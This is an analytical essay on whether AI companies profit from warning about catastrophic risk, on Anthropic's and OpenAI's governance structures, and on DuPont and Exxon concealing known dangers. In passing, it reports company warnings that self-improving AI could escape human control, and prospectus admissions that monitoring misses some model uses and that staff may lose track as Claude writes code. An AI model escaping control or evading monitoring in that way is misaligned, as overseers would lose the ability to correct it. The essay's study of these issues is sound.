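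Anthropic's prospectus provides better evidence. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic has also warned that this process could escape human control. Investors had access to both claims when they bought more than $81 billion of shares, though that doesn't show that the warnings raised the price.

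One of Anthropic's warnings can be checked against the product. Amodei says the company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber-defence partners use them until June, because they were so good at hacking. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the models were a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better they were in practice at finding them. The warning therefore had a real basis, even if some of the excitement around it went too far.

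Warnings can also attract worried researchers and cautious business customers, such as banks and hospitals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company is now dropping it. If she is right, Anthropic presumably came to value the freedom to keep up with rivals more than the benefits of appearing safe.

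The evidence that AI companies gain by warning is stronger for recruiting staff than for winning customers. Amodei says that some recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices. But according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he also says that rivals sometimes win business by pointing out how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. And an honest warning would attract a worried researcher just as well as an exaggerated one.

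The third mechanism is regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose frightened legislators require every AI developer to hold a licence that costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If the start-up gave up and the large company made more than $20 million a year from the start-up's former customers, it would profit from the rule.

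In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "regulatory capture", bending the rules in its own favour, to force "woke AI" on the public, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic's principles included "speaking honestly about risks and benefits".

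The record mostly doesn't fit Sacks's theory. Amodei lists Anthropic's role in California's SB 53 among the safety decisions that he says hurt the company commercially, and that law puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, not on start-ups. Altman did ask the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but by 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", which is hard to explain if he had wanted licences to keep out small rivals.

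A federal bill drafted by Anthropic and leaked in October 2026 fits the theory better. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. His defence appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. A large company that faces many state rules could gain from having them overridden, even if no start-up went out of business.

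The last mechanism is distraction from present harms. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have found a new tactic, which is to talk about enormous future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always minimised them.

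Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models that none of them observed. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of a statement on extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then praised the companies' voluntary rules. Months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act, which dealt with present harms such as discrimination.

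This shows that the warnings were convenient for the companies, but not that they caused the change in policy. Businesses also lobby against regulation without mentioning extinction. In experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators have limited time, though, so they may be easier to distract than the participants were.

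### What executives have said

The one-sentence statement that von der Leyen repeated came out in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. So did several co-founders of their companies, as well as Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and Bill Gates, who no longer had a formal role at Microsoft.

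Most chief executives of the richest technology companies did not sign. A freelance journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter surveyed their public remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024, and found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. The journalist argued that if talk of extinction really helped these companies, their chief executives should be its loudest promoters.

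The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, includes a related indicator in its ratings of eight AI developers. It uses public statements, interviews and signatures to describe how openly each company and its leaders discuss extreme risks. According to the late-2025 edition, Anthropic and its leaders did so "regularly and pro-actively", OpenAI's did so sometimes, and Meta's rarely. The table combines the two records.

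| Company | Legal form | Main business | Leaders' public position up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | AI models | Amodei warns often, including of threats to millions of lives |
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit; public benefit corporation since October 2025 | AI models | Altman warned of extinction, then became more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Advertising and cloud computing (Alphabet) | Hassabis warns often; Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rarely does |
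| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Software and cloud computing | Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Advertising | Zuckerberg prefers to focus on the risks "we see today" |
| Amazon | Ordinary company | Retail and cloud computing | Jeff Bezos thinks AI is likelier to save people than destroy them |
| Nvidia | Ordinary company | Chips | Jensen Huang said AI was no different from a microwave oven |

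The indicator measures how much leaders talk about danger, so it can't distinguish an honest warning from a sales pitch. The institute also isn't neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, the remarks are public and show a clear pattern. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2024 that AI's benefits would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction.

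### Why some warn and others reassure

Legal form only partly explains the table. The four companies whose leaders play down the risk are ordinary companies, and the two most associated with warnings are not. But Hassabis works for an ordinary listed company, and Musk has warned for over a decade while running another, Tesla. Altman's tone softened while a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI. In a September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs.

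Google's example offers some support for the legal explanation, because Hassabis, who runs a division, speaks more frankly about the risks than Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's shareholders. Even Pichai told a television interviewer in 2023 that humanity might lose control of the technology, though by 2025 he was saying that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

Founders' beliefs better explain the companies' starting positions. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI existed. Zuckerberg was already trying to get Musk to tone down his warnings in 2014. Founders' beliefs probably shaped the companies' legal forms too, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its public benefit structure as "consistent with our commitment" to safety.

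A company's line of business probably also affects whether it gains by warning. A company that sells little except advanced models gains most if people believe those models are extraordinarily powerful. Meta and Amazon have large older businesses that alarmed legislators could damage. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose sales if the whole industry slowed down. But Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon owns one in Anthropic. Both would also profit if warnings made those companies more valuable, yet their leaders have mostly reassured people.

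Most plausibly, beliefs determined who started out warning, and commercial pressure then softened some of the warnings. *The Obsolete Newsletter* makes this argument and cites Amodei's 2024 essay on how well AI could turn out as an example of the same change of emphasis.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Defenders of the companies point out that the warnings came before the companies had revenue. That rules out selling to customers as the original motive, but the warnings could still have helped attract the donors and researchers a young laboratory needs first. A commenter on the forum argued that Altman's record looks like that of someone who used warnings of extinction to win support for OpenAI, then dropped the subject once it interfered with profit. The survey's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

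Many scientists without a product to sell share the concern. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, both signed the 2023 statement, and Bengio has never taken a job at a large technology company. They could be wrong. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, called the worry "complete B.S." while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. But the companies didn't invent the idea, and anyone who attributes their warnings to self-interest has to explain why so many people who gain nothing from the idea believe it.

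Warnings also hurt companies, for example through the political backlash that Anthropic described to investors. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine safety decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote that holding back Mythos probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is a stronger reply than pointing to the warnings alone, because losing a lead over rivals hurts a company more than issuing a warning does. It isn't decisive, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also brings a company very good publicity.

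There is a little evidence of what executives think in private. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the concern with "basically everyone relevant", told the survey's author that it was "usually" genuine. Zuckerberg's 2014 meeting with Musk, described in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, suggests that at least one executive thought warnings were bad for business. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their push into AI.

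Sincere belief can still be profitable. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively. Executives who are sure the world is safer with them in the lead can treat every sale as a contribution to safety, without needing to exaggerate anything.

### Loud about AI, quiet about the product

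A company could exaggerate the risk from AI in general and also play down the risk from a product it sells. If a chief executive says that AI might end civilization, customers have no reason to switch suppliers, because the warning applies equally to all of them. The warning also makes the company sound important and responsible. If the same executive says that the company's newest model helps beginners make viruses, customers could switch to a competitor, regulators could ban the model, and lawyers could quote the statement against the company.

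Some of Anthropic's critics think it plays down catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But in September 2026, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he changed the subject to an employee who had resigned, according to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

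Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus. He writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making its models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He thinks it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business.

These examples show a company becoming vaguer when the question is direct or the audience is investors. The more serious charge, that it hid a specific finding about a model, would need separate evidence. Anthropic fits the pattern only partly, because it has also published many alarming results about products it was selling.

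### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

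The signers disagree about almost everything else. Soares thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who had signed the 2023 statement and co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic. They could all agree on the text because it leaves open whether Anthropic's warnings are true. Soares finds it scandalous that the company believes its warnings and builds the technology anyway.

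Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, is more specific. It charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, gave up its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge matches Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and the second is accurate. But the signers also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair because the company announced the change publicly.

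Amodei had answered much of this a month earlier, when he published his list of nine decisions in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better, but stood by its "race to the top", the strategy of showing rivals that responsible development is possible. He wrote that this works only for a company at the frontier. The argument gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its shareholders would want anyway, so it is hard to tell from its decision to keep competing which motive is stronger.

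## Whether public benefit structures free a board to speak

If the duty to shareholders keeps AI companies quiet about catastrophic risk, then companies whose directors owe a different duty should say more. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such directors, but neither allows a clear before-and-after comparison, because Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation and OpenAI as a nonprofit, so neither switched from the ordinary duty to the new one. The software company Veeva Systems did switch in 2021, eight years after it listed its shares, as Ortutay notes, but it has no comparable danger to warn about. The remaining evidence is the law itself, the record of OpenAI's board, and who could overrule Anthropic's board.

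### What the Delaware statute changes

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The statute doesn't assign weights to these interests, so one board could give outsiders ten times as much weight as another, and both could say they had struck a balance.

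In the earlier example, a warning left shareholders $5 billion worse off and society $40 billion better off. Directors of an ordinary company would be unwise to record that trade-off as their reason for issuing the warning, but directors of a public benefit corporation can do so safely. They satisfy their duties if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if their decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute's main contribution to candour is that a board no longer has to pretend a warning will recover its cost to shareholders.

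But the statute equally protects directors who stay silent. Suppose they study an alarming virus test, consider the public, and decide that humanity will be better off if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals, which means not frightening its customers. Their decision is also informed. Owning a lot of the company's stock doesn't by itself give them a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict who get the balance wrong have not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the usual exemption from damages still covers them.

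The statute gives the public no rights against directors. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the public's interests with profit, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such suits far easier to bring. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so 2% was worth about $19 billion. A few campaigners could now pool their savings to buy enough shares and sue the board for neglecting the public, but a hedge fund could just as easily sue it for neglecting profit, and directors would have the same protection in both cases.

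The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report has to set out the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board in effect judges the company by standards it chose itself, and it can keep the report private unless the charter or bylaws require publication. A board whose objectives were all about curing diseases could comply without mentioning a test result that showed its AI was dangerous.

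Anthropic does more than this minimum. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, and the company promises a new one every year. The report's assessment begins with the technical problems of AI safety, and the report ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The promise is welcome, but the statute doesn't require it.

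### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court there ruled on its directors' duties until July 29, 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower, a student lender that was about to have less cash than its own loan agreements required. Two of its creditors, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered roughly $28 million on terms that would let them raise their stake to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better offer and accepted this one without a stockholder vote. Other stockholders, whose combined share could fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued.

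If MPower had been an ordinary company, *Revlon* would have required its directors to get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have this duty because it contradicts their balancing duty, and he dismissed the suit. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the stockholders had complained only that the committee didn't search hard enough for a better deal. Because directors must inform themselves about all three interests, a complaint about price alone did not show that they were uninformed. The stockholders could also have overcome the protection by showing that the company had received essentially nothing in return, a test that Cook called "extreme and rarely satisfied".

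Cook left open whether courts should review the sale of a public benefit corporation more strictly than its everyday decisions. Even so, under the ruling, a bidder who planned to keep quiet about dangers could not force the board of a candid AI company to sell simply by offering the most money. The board could prefer a lower bidder with a better safety team.

Lawyers who advise companies seem pleased with the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect boards with a rational purpose to have "significant protection and flexibility". All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which worked on Anthropic's listing. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, recommend that boards record in their minutes how they considered each of the three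 interests. If boards do this, a later lawsuit or investigation might at least reveal what directors thought the public stood to lose.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's old board was freer than any public benefit board, since it owed no duties to investors. When it dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that people still dispute what happened, although an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the dismissal.

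If the review is right, the board was not trying to warn the public about a dangerous model, so its defeat is weak evidence of what would happen to a board that did. The directors complained instead that their chief executive had kept information from them, which matters here because a board can't disclose what its managers don't tell it, whatever its duties are.

The directors' freedom didn't make them especially forthcoming either. Outsiders were still arguing about their motives three years later. The directors may have had good reasons to say so little, such as the risk that Altman would sue, but a duty to shareholders wasn't one of them.

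Some of the former directors testified that Altman had misled them in the trial of Musk's suit over OpenAI, which ended in May 2026 when a federal jury ruled against Musk. The verdict leaves the company's current structure in place and adds no new legal check on how the board treats the company's mission.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. Those directors must now weigh investors' financial interests, which the old board did not have to do. By itself, that change should have made OpenAI slightly less free to speak about catastrophic risk.

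The attorneys general of Delaware and California, however, could have objected to the restructuring, and they obtained conditions on it. One condition, as even critics of the restructuring acknowledge, ranks the charitable mission above shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. The statute alone requires directors only to balance such interests, so OpenAI's directors could decide that a $10 billion loss outweighed a modest gain in public safety, but the condition doesn't let that loss outweigh the mission.

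Much then depends on what counts as a safety decision. Deciding whether to release a model that helps people make viruses plainly counts. Deciding whether to call that ability "serious" or "modest" in a system card arguably counts too, since other people use the card to protect themselves, but a company lawyer could call it a communications decision. If the lawyer prevailed, the ordinary balance would apply and the board would again weigh investors' financial interests.

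OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California also strengthens the Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Customers would probably notice a halted release but might never hear about a change in procedure.

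But under OpenAI's own framework, an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem and then choose to overrule him. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer.

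Aprill thinks these protections are better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly making grants. She also points out that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because the law doesn't require it to disclose much.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic limited investors' influence from the start, and its stock market listing has left public shareholders with even less. Its registration statement divides its stock into five classes.

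| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
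| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how much new stock the company issues or how many of their own shares the founders give away. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

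The trust directly elects three of the seven board members. The other stockholders elect another three, and the founders' majority decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but according to Ortutay it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The deciding vote on a divided board therefore belongs to someone acceptable to both sides. News reports often count that seat as the trust's, giving it four of the seven, which is only roughly right.

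Anthropic's structure is good at protecting founders who want to speak about risk, but weaker at overcoming founders who would rather stay quiet. If the founders want to publish a frightening test result, shareholders who object can sell their shares but can't vote the directors out. When the trustees want the result published and the founders don't, the trustees can give advice and request an outside review of the company's risk report. If that fails, they need their three directors to win over the seventh. Gadinis similarly told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers and might be unable to remove a majority of the board.

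The trust has more power over some risk reports. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and a senior safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead with a model. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already about as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Trustees could withhold approval until the company made the report franker. That would take nerve with a launch date approaching, and Sharma asks how the company would settle such a disagreement.

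Few outsiders could enforce these arrangements. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, other investors can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At a company worth $2 trillion, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. A shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue over the balancing duty but not over a breach of the trust agreement.

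The trust also depends on the character of its members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The current trustees are the health charity head Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his work as a trustee, but trustees are less detached from the company if they can later take senior jobs there.

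### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, but stockholders can change the trust's powers. A 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quoted a 2023 account in which legal scholars said that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic confirmed that stockholders would not need the trustees' consent. The post's author suspected that the power to elect directors might mean little if investors could take it away.

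The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, overruling the trust is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which employees' Class E shares can vote, and the founders and employees do not need public shareholders to agree.

This would give Anthropic's employees part of the power to override the trust. They could use it by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did to bring Altman back. Whether that is bad for candour depends on what they want. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, but they also own shares, and they might have to choose between the two if a vote were held in a week when the share price was falling.

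### What happens when guardians use their power

Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think guardians like these trustees are dangerous unless somebody can remove them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to guard a company's mission will harm both its investors and the mission.

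When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the licensee sell permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

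Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats while he stayed. He doubts that the 2025 restructuring constrains the company any more than the old structure did, because Altman picked the current board. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, he also wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions.

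The theory rests on only three companies, one of which, Anthropic, has not yet had such a crisis. Other things probably contributed to Unilever's losses, since the holdings the states sold were worth only a tiny fraction of the fall in its market value. OpenAI is a doubtful example of guardians damaging safety if the dismissal wasn't about safety.

The theory is also weaker for warnings than for other decisions. Unilever could reverse the licensing decision and OpenAI could rehire Altman, but nobody can take back a test result once it is published. Investors might replace guardians who embarrassed them with more discreet ones, but the public would still have the first warning.

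Fried preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. He expected trustees who knew this to push the company "in a certain direction" without going too far. His comments appeared on June 1, almost five months before Anthropic published its registration statement. If founders and employees alone can now overrule the trust, the trustees still have to be careful, but about offending insiders. Public shareholders, whom this power was supposed to protect, would get little from it.

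Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard, drew almost the opposite conclusion in a 2023 article that Board Agenda summarised. He argued that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. By that standard Anthropic has gone only halfway, because it has limited investors' power but given seven founders a majority of the ordinary vote. Fried regards that majority as a useful check on the trust, but on Tallarita's argument it looks like the way the profit motive regains influence.

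Tallarita also thought independence was not enough, since directors need some reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. This is a good objection to relying on trustees with no financial stake, who can speak without losing money but have no financial incentive to confront the founders. He also recommended "cognitive distance", meaning that some directors should see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. Bernanke and Stubbs may provide that distance. Choosing trustees like them leaves the trust with less AI expertise, however, and Mowshowitz complains that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

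Tallarita concluded that even creative company structures could help only for a while, and that governments must eventually take over control of catastrophic risks. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's structure on the podcast episode *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), which covered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Fried might well accept that no structure now guarantees that such a commitment will last, but Fried and Tallarita differ on whether investors should have the final say in the meantime.

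### Whether a listing makes a company more open

Gadinis is more hopeful about the stock market. He told Ortutay that outsiders would get "a lot more information" from Anthropic if it were publicly listed, partly because securities law requires disclosure and partly because the company would answer investors' questions to earn their trust.

The trust agreement is a small example in his favour. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that outsiders could not read the trust's rules. Four days later Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement. It released the document because of a share sale, after years of criticism from people who worry about AI had failed to produce it.

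It is easier to make a company disclose who controls it than what its models have done recently. Gadinis (2026) praises Anthropic for writing rules before the law demands them and for explaining decisions such as holding back Mythos. He thinks it is weakest at monitoring and reporting its own failures. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, he writes, insiders knew long before anyone else did. An added difficulty at Anthropic is that insiders may not know either. The company admits in its prospectus that its monitoring misses some uses of its models, and that its staff may lose track of what is going on as Claude writes more of its code.

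## What older industries did when they knew of a danger

In a few older industries, lawsuits have given researchers and judges access to companies' files. This let them compare what insiders knew about a danger with what the company told the public, and in one case estimate how much the company's silence was worth to shareholders.

### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with PFOA, a chemical known inside the company as C8. By 2003, its West Virginia plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, soil and water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents. Zingales is one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift.

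By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats, and DuPont began monitoring the babies of seven women who had worked with C8. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found C8 in it.

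That May, the heads of nine business units met with scientific and legal staff. They could stop using C8, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting later sums into their value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
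| Profit from using C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $19 million |
| Harm to the neighbours' health (a deliberately low estimate) | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The incinerator was clearly the best choice for society, but whether it was best for shareholders depended on the chance of getting caught. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion, but mostly in 2005 and 2017. Money invested safely in 1984 earned 9.8% a year, so about $100 million set aside then would have covered those payments. Spending $19 million on the incinerator to avoid a $100 million penalty would therefore have benefited shareholders only if the chance of the penalty was above 19%.

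Shapira and Zingales doubt that any executive would have put the chance that high, because DuPont was caught through bad luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farmer's case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay local people $400 each to take blood tests and give interviews, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If each event had an even chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%. That calculation is a little too simple, since other events might also have exposed the company.

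The estimate leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation and stops in 2017, but later penalties would not change it much. Another $1 billion paid in 2023 would have been worth about $26 million in 1984, which would lower the break-even chance from 19% to about 15%.

What the executives believed is less clear. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a "consensus" that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, but it left out important findings. The documents show executives avoiding better evidence, though they don't prove that anyone consciously chose to poison the neighbours. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer ran workshops on how not to leave a paper trail.

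Shareholders benefited from this, but there is no sign that they asked for it or that anyone told them. The board's bonuses depended on earnings, and its members included the chief executive of Seagram, a large shareholder. But the documents don't show the board taking part in the decision, and the legal department, which might have been expected to raise a duty to shareholders, wanted to stop. Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote would have helped, because Seagram had too much money at stake and the executives would probably have kept the worst facts from the other shareholders.

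The executives themselves had little to fear. By 2003, when the national press began covering the story, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. In 2012, an independent panel of scientists linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### Exxon's climate projections

DuPont's neighbours had never heard of C8. Exxon, by contrast, cast doubt on a danger that outside scientists were also studying.

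In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every available projection that ExxonMobil's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003, many of which the scientists modelled themselves. They compared each projection with the temperatures that followed. They also checked whether it would have held up if the scientists had known future carbon dioxide emissions, so that wrong assumptions about the economy would not count against the climate model.

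Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.2°C per decade. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that nothing will change. Exxon's projections averaged about 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

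In 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models". In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of "exaggerating uncertainties", feigning ignorance about when human-caused warming would become measurable, and staying silent about the danger that its fossil fuel assets would lose value.

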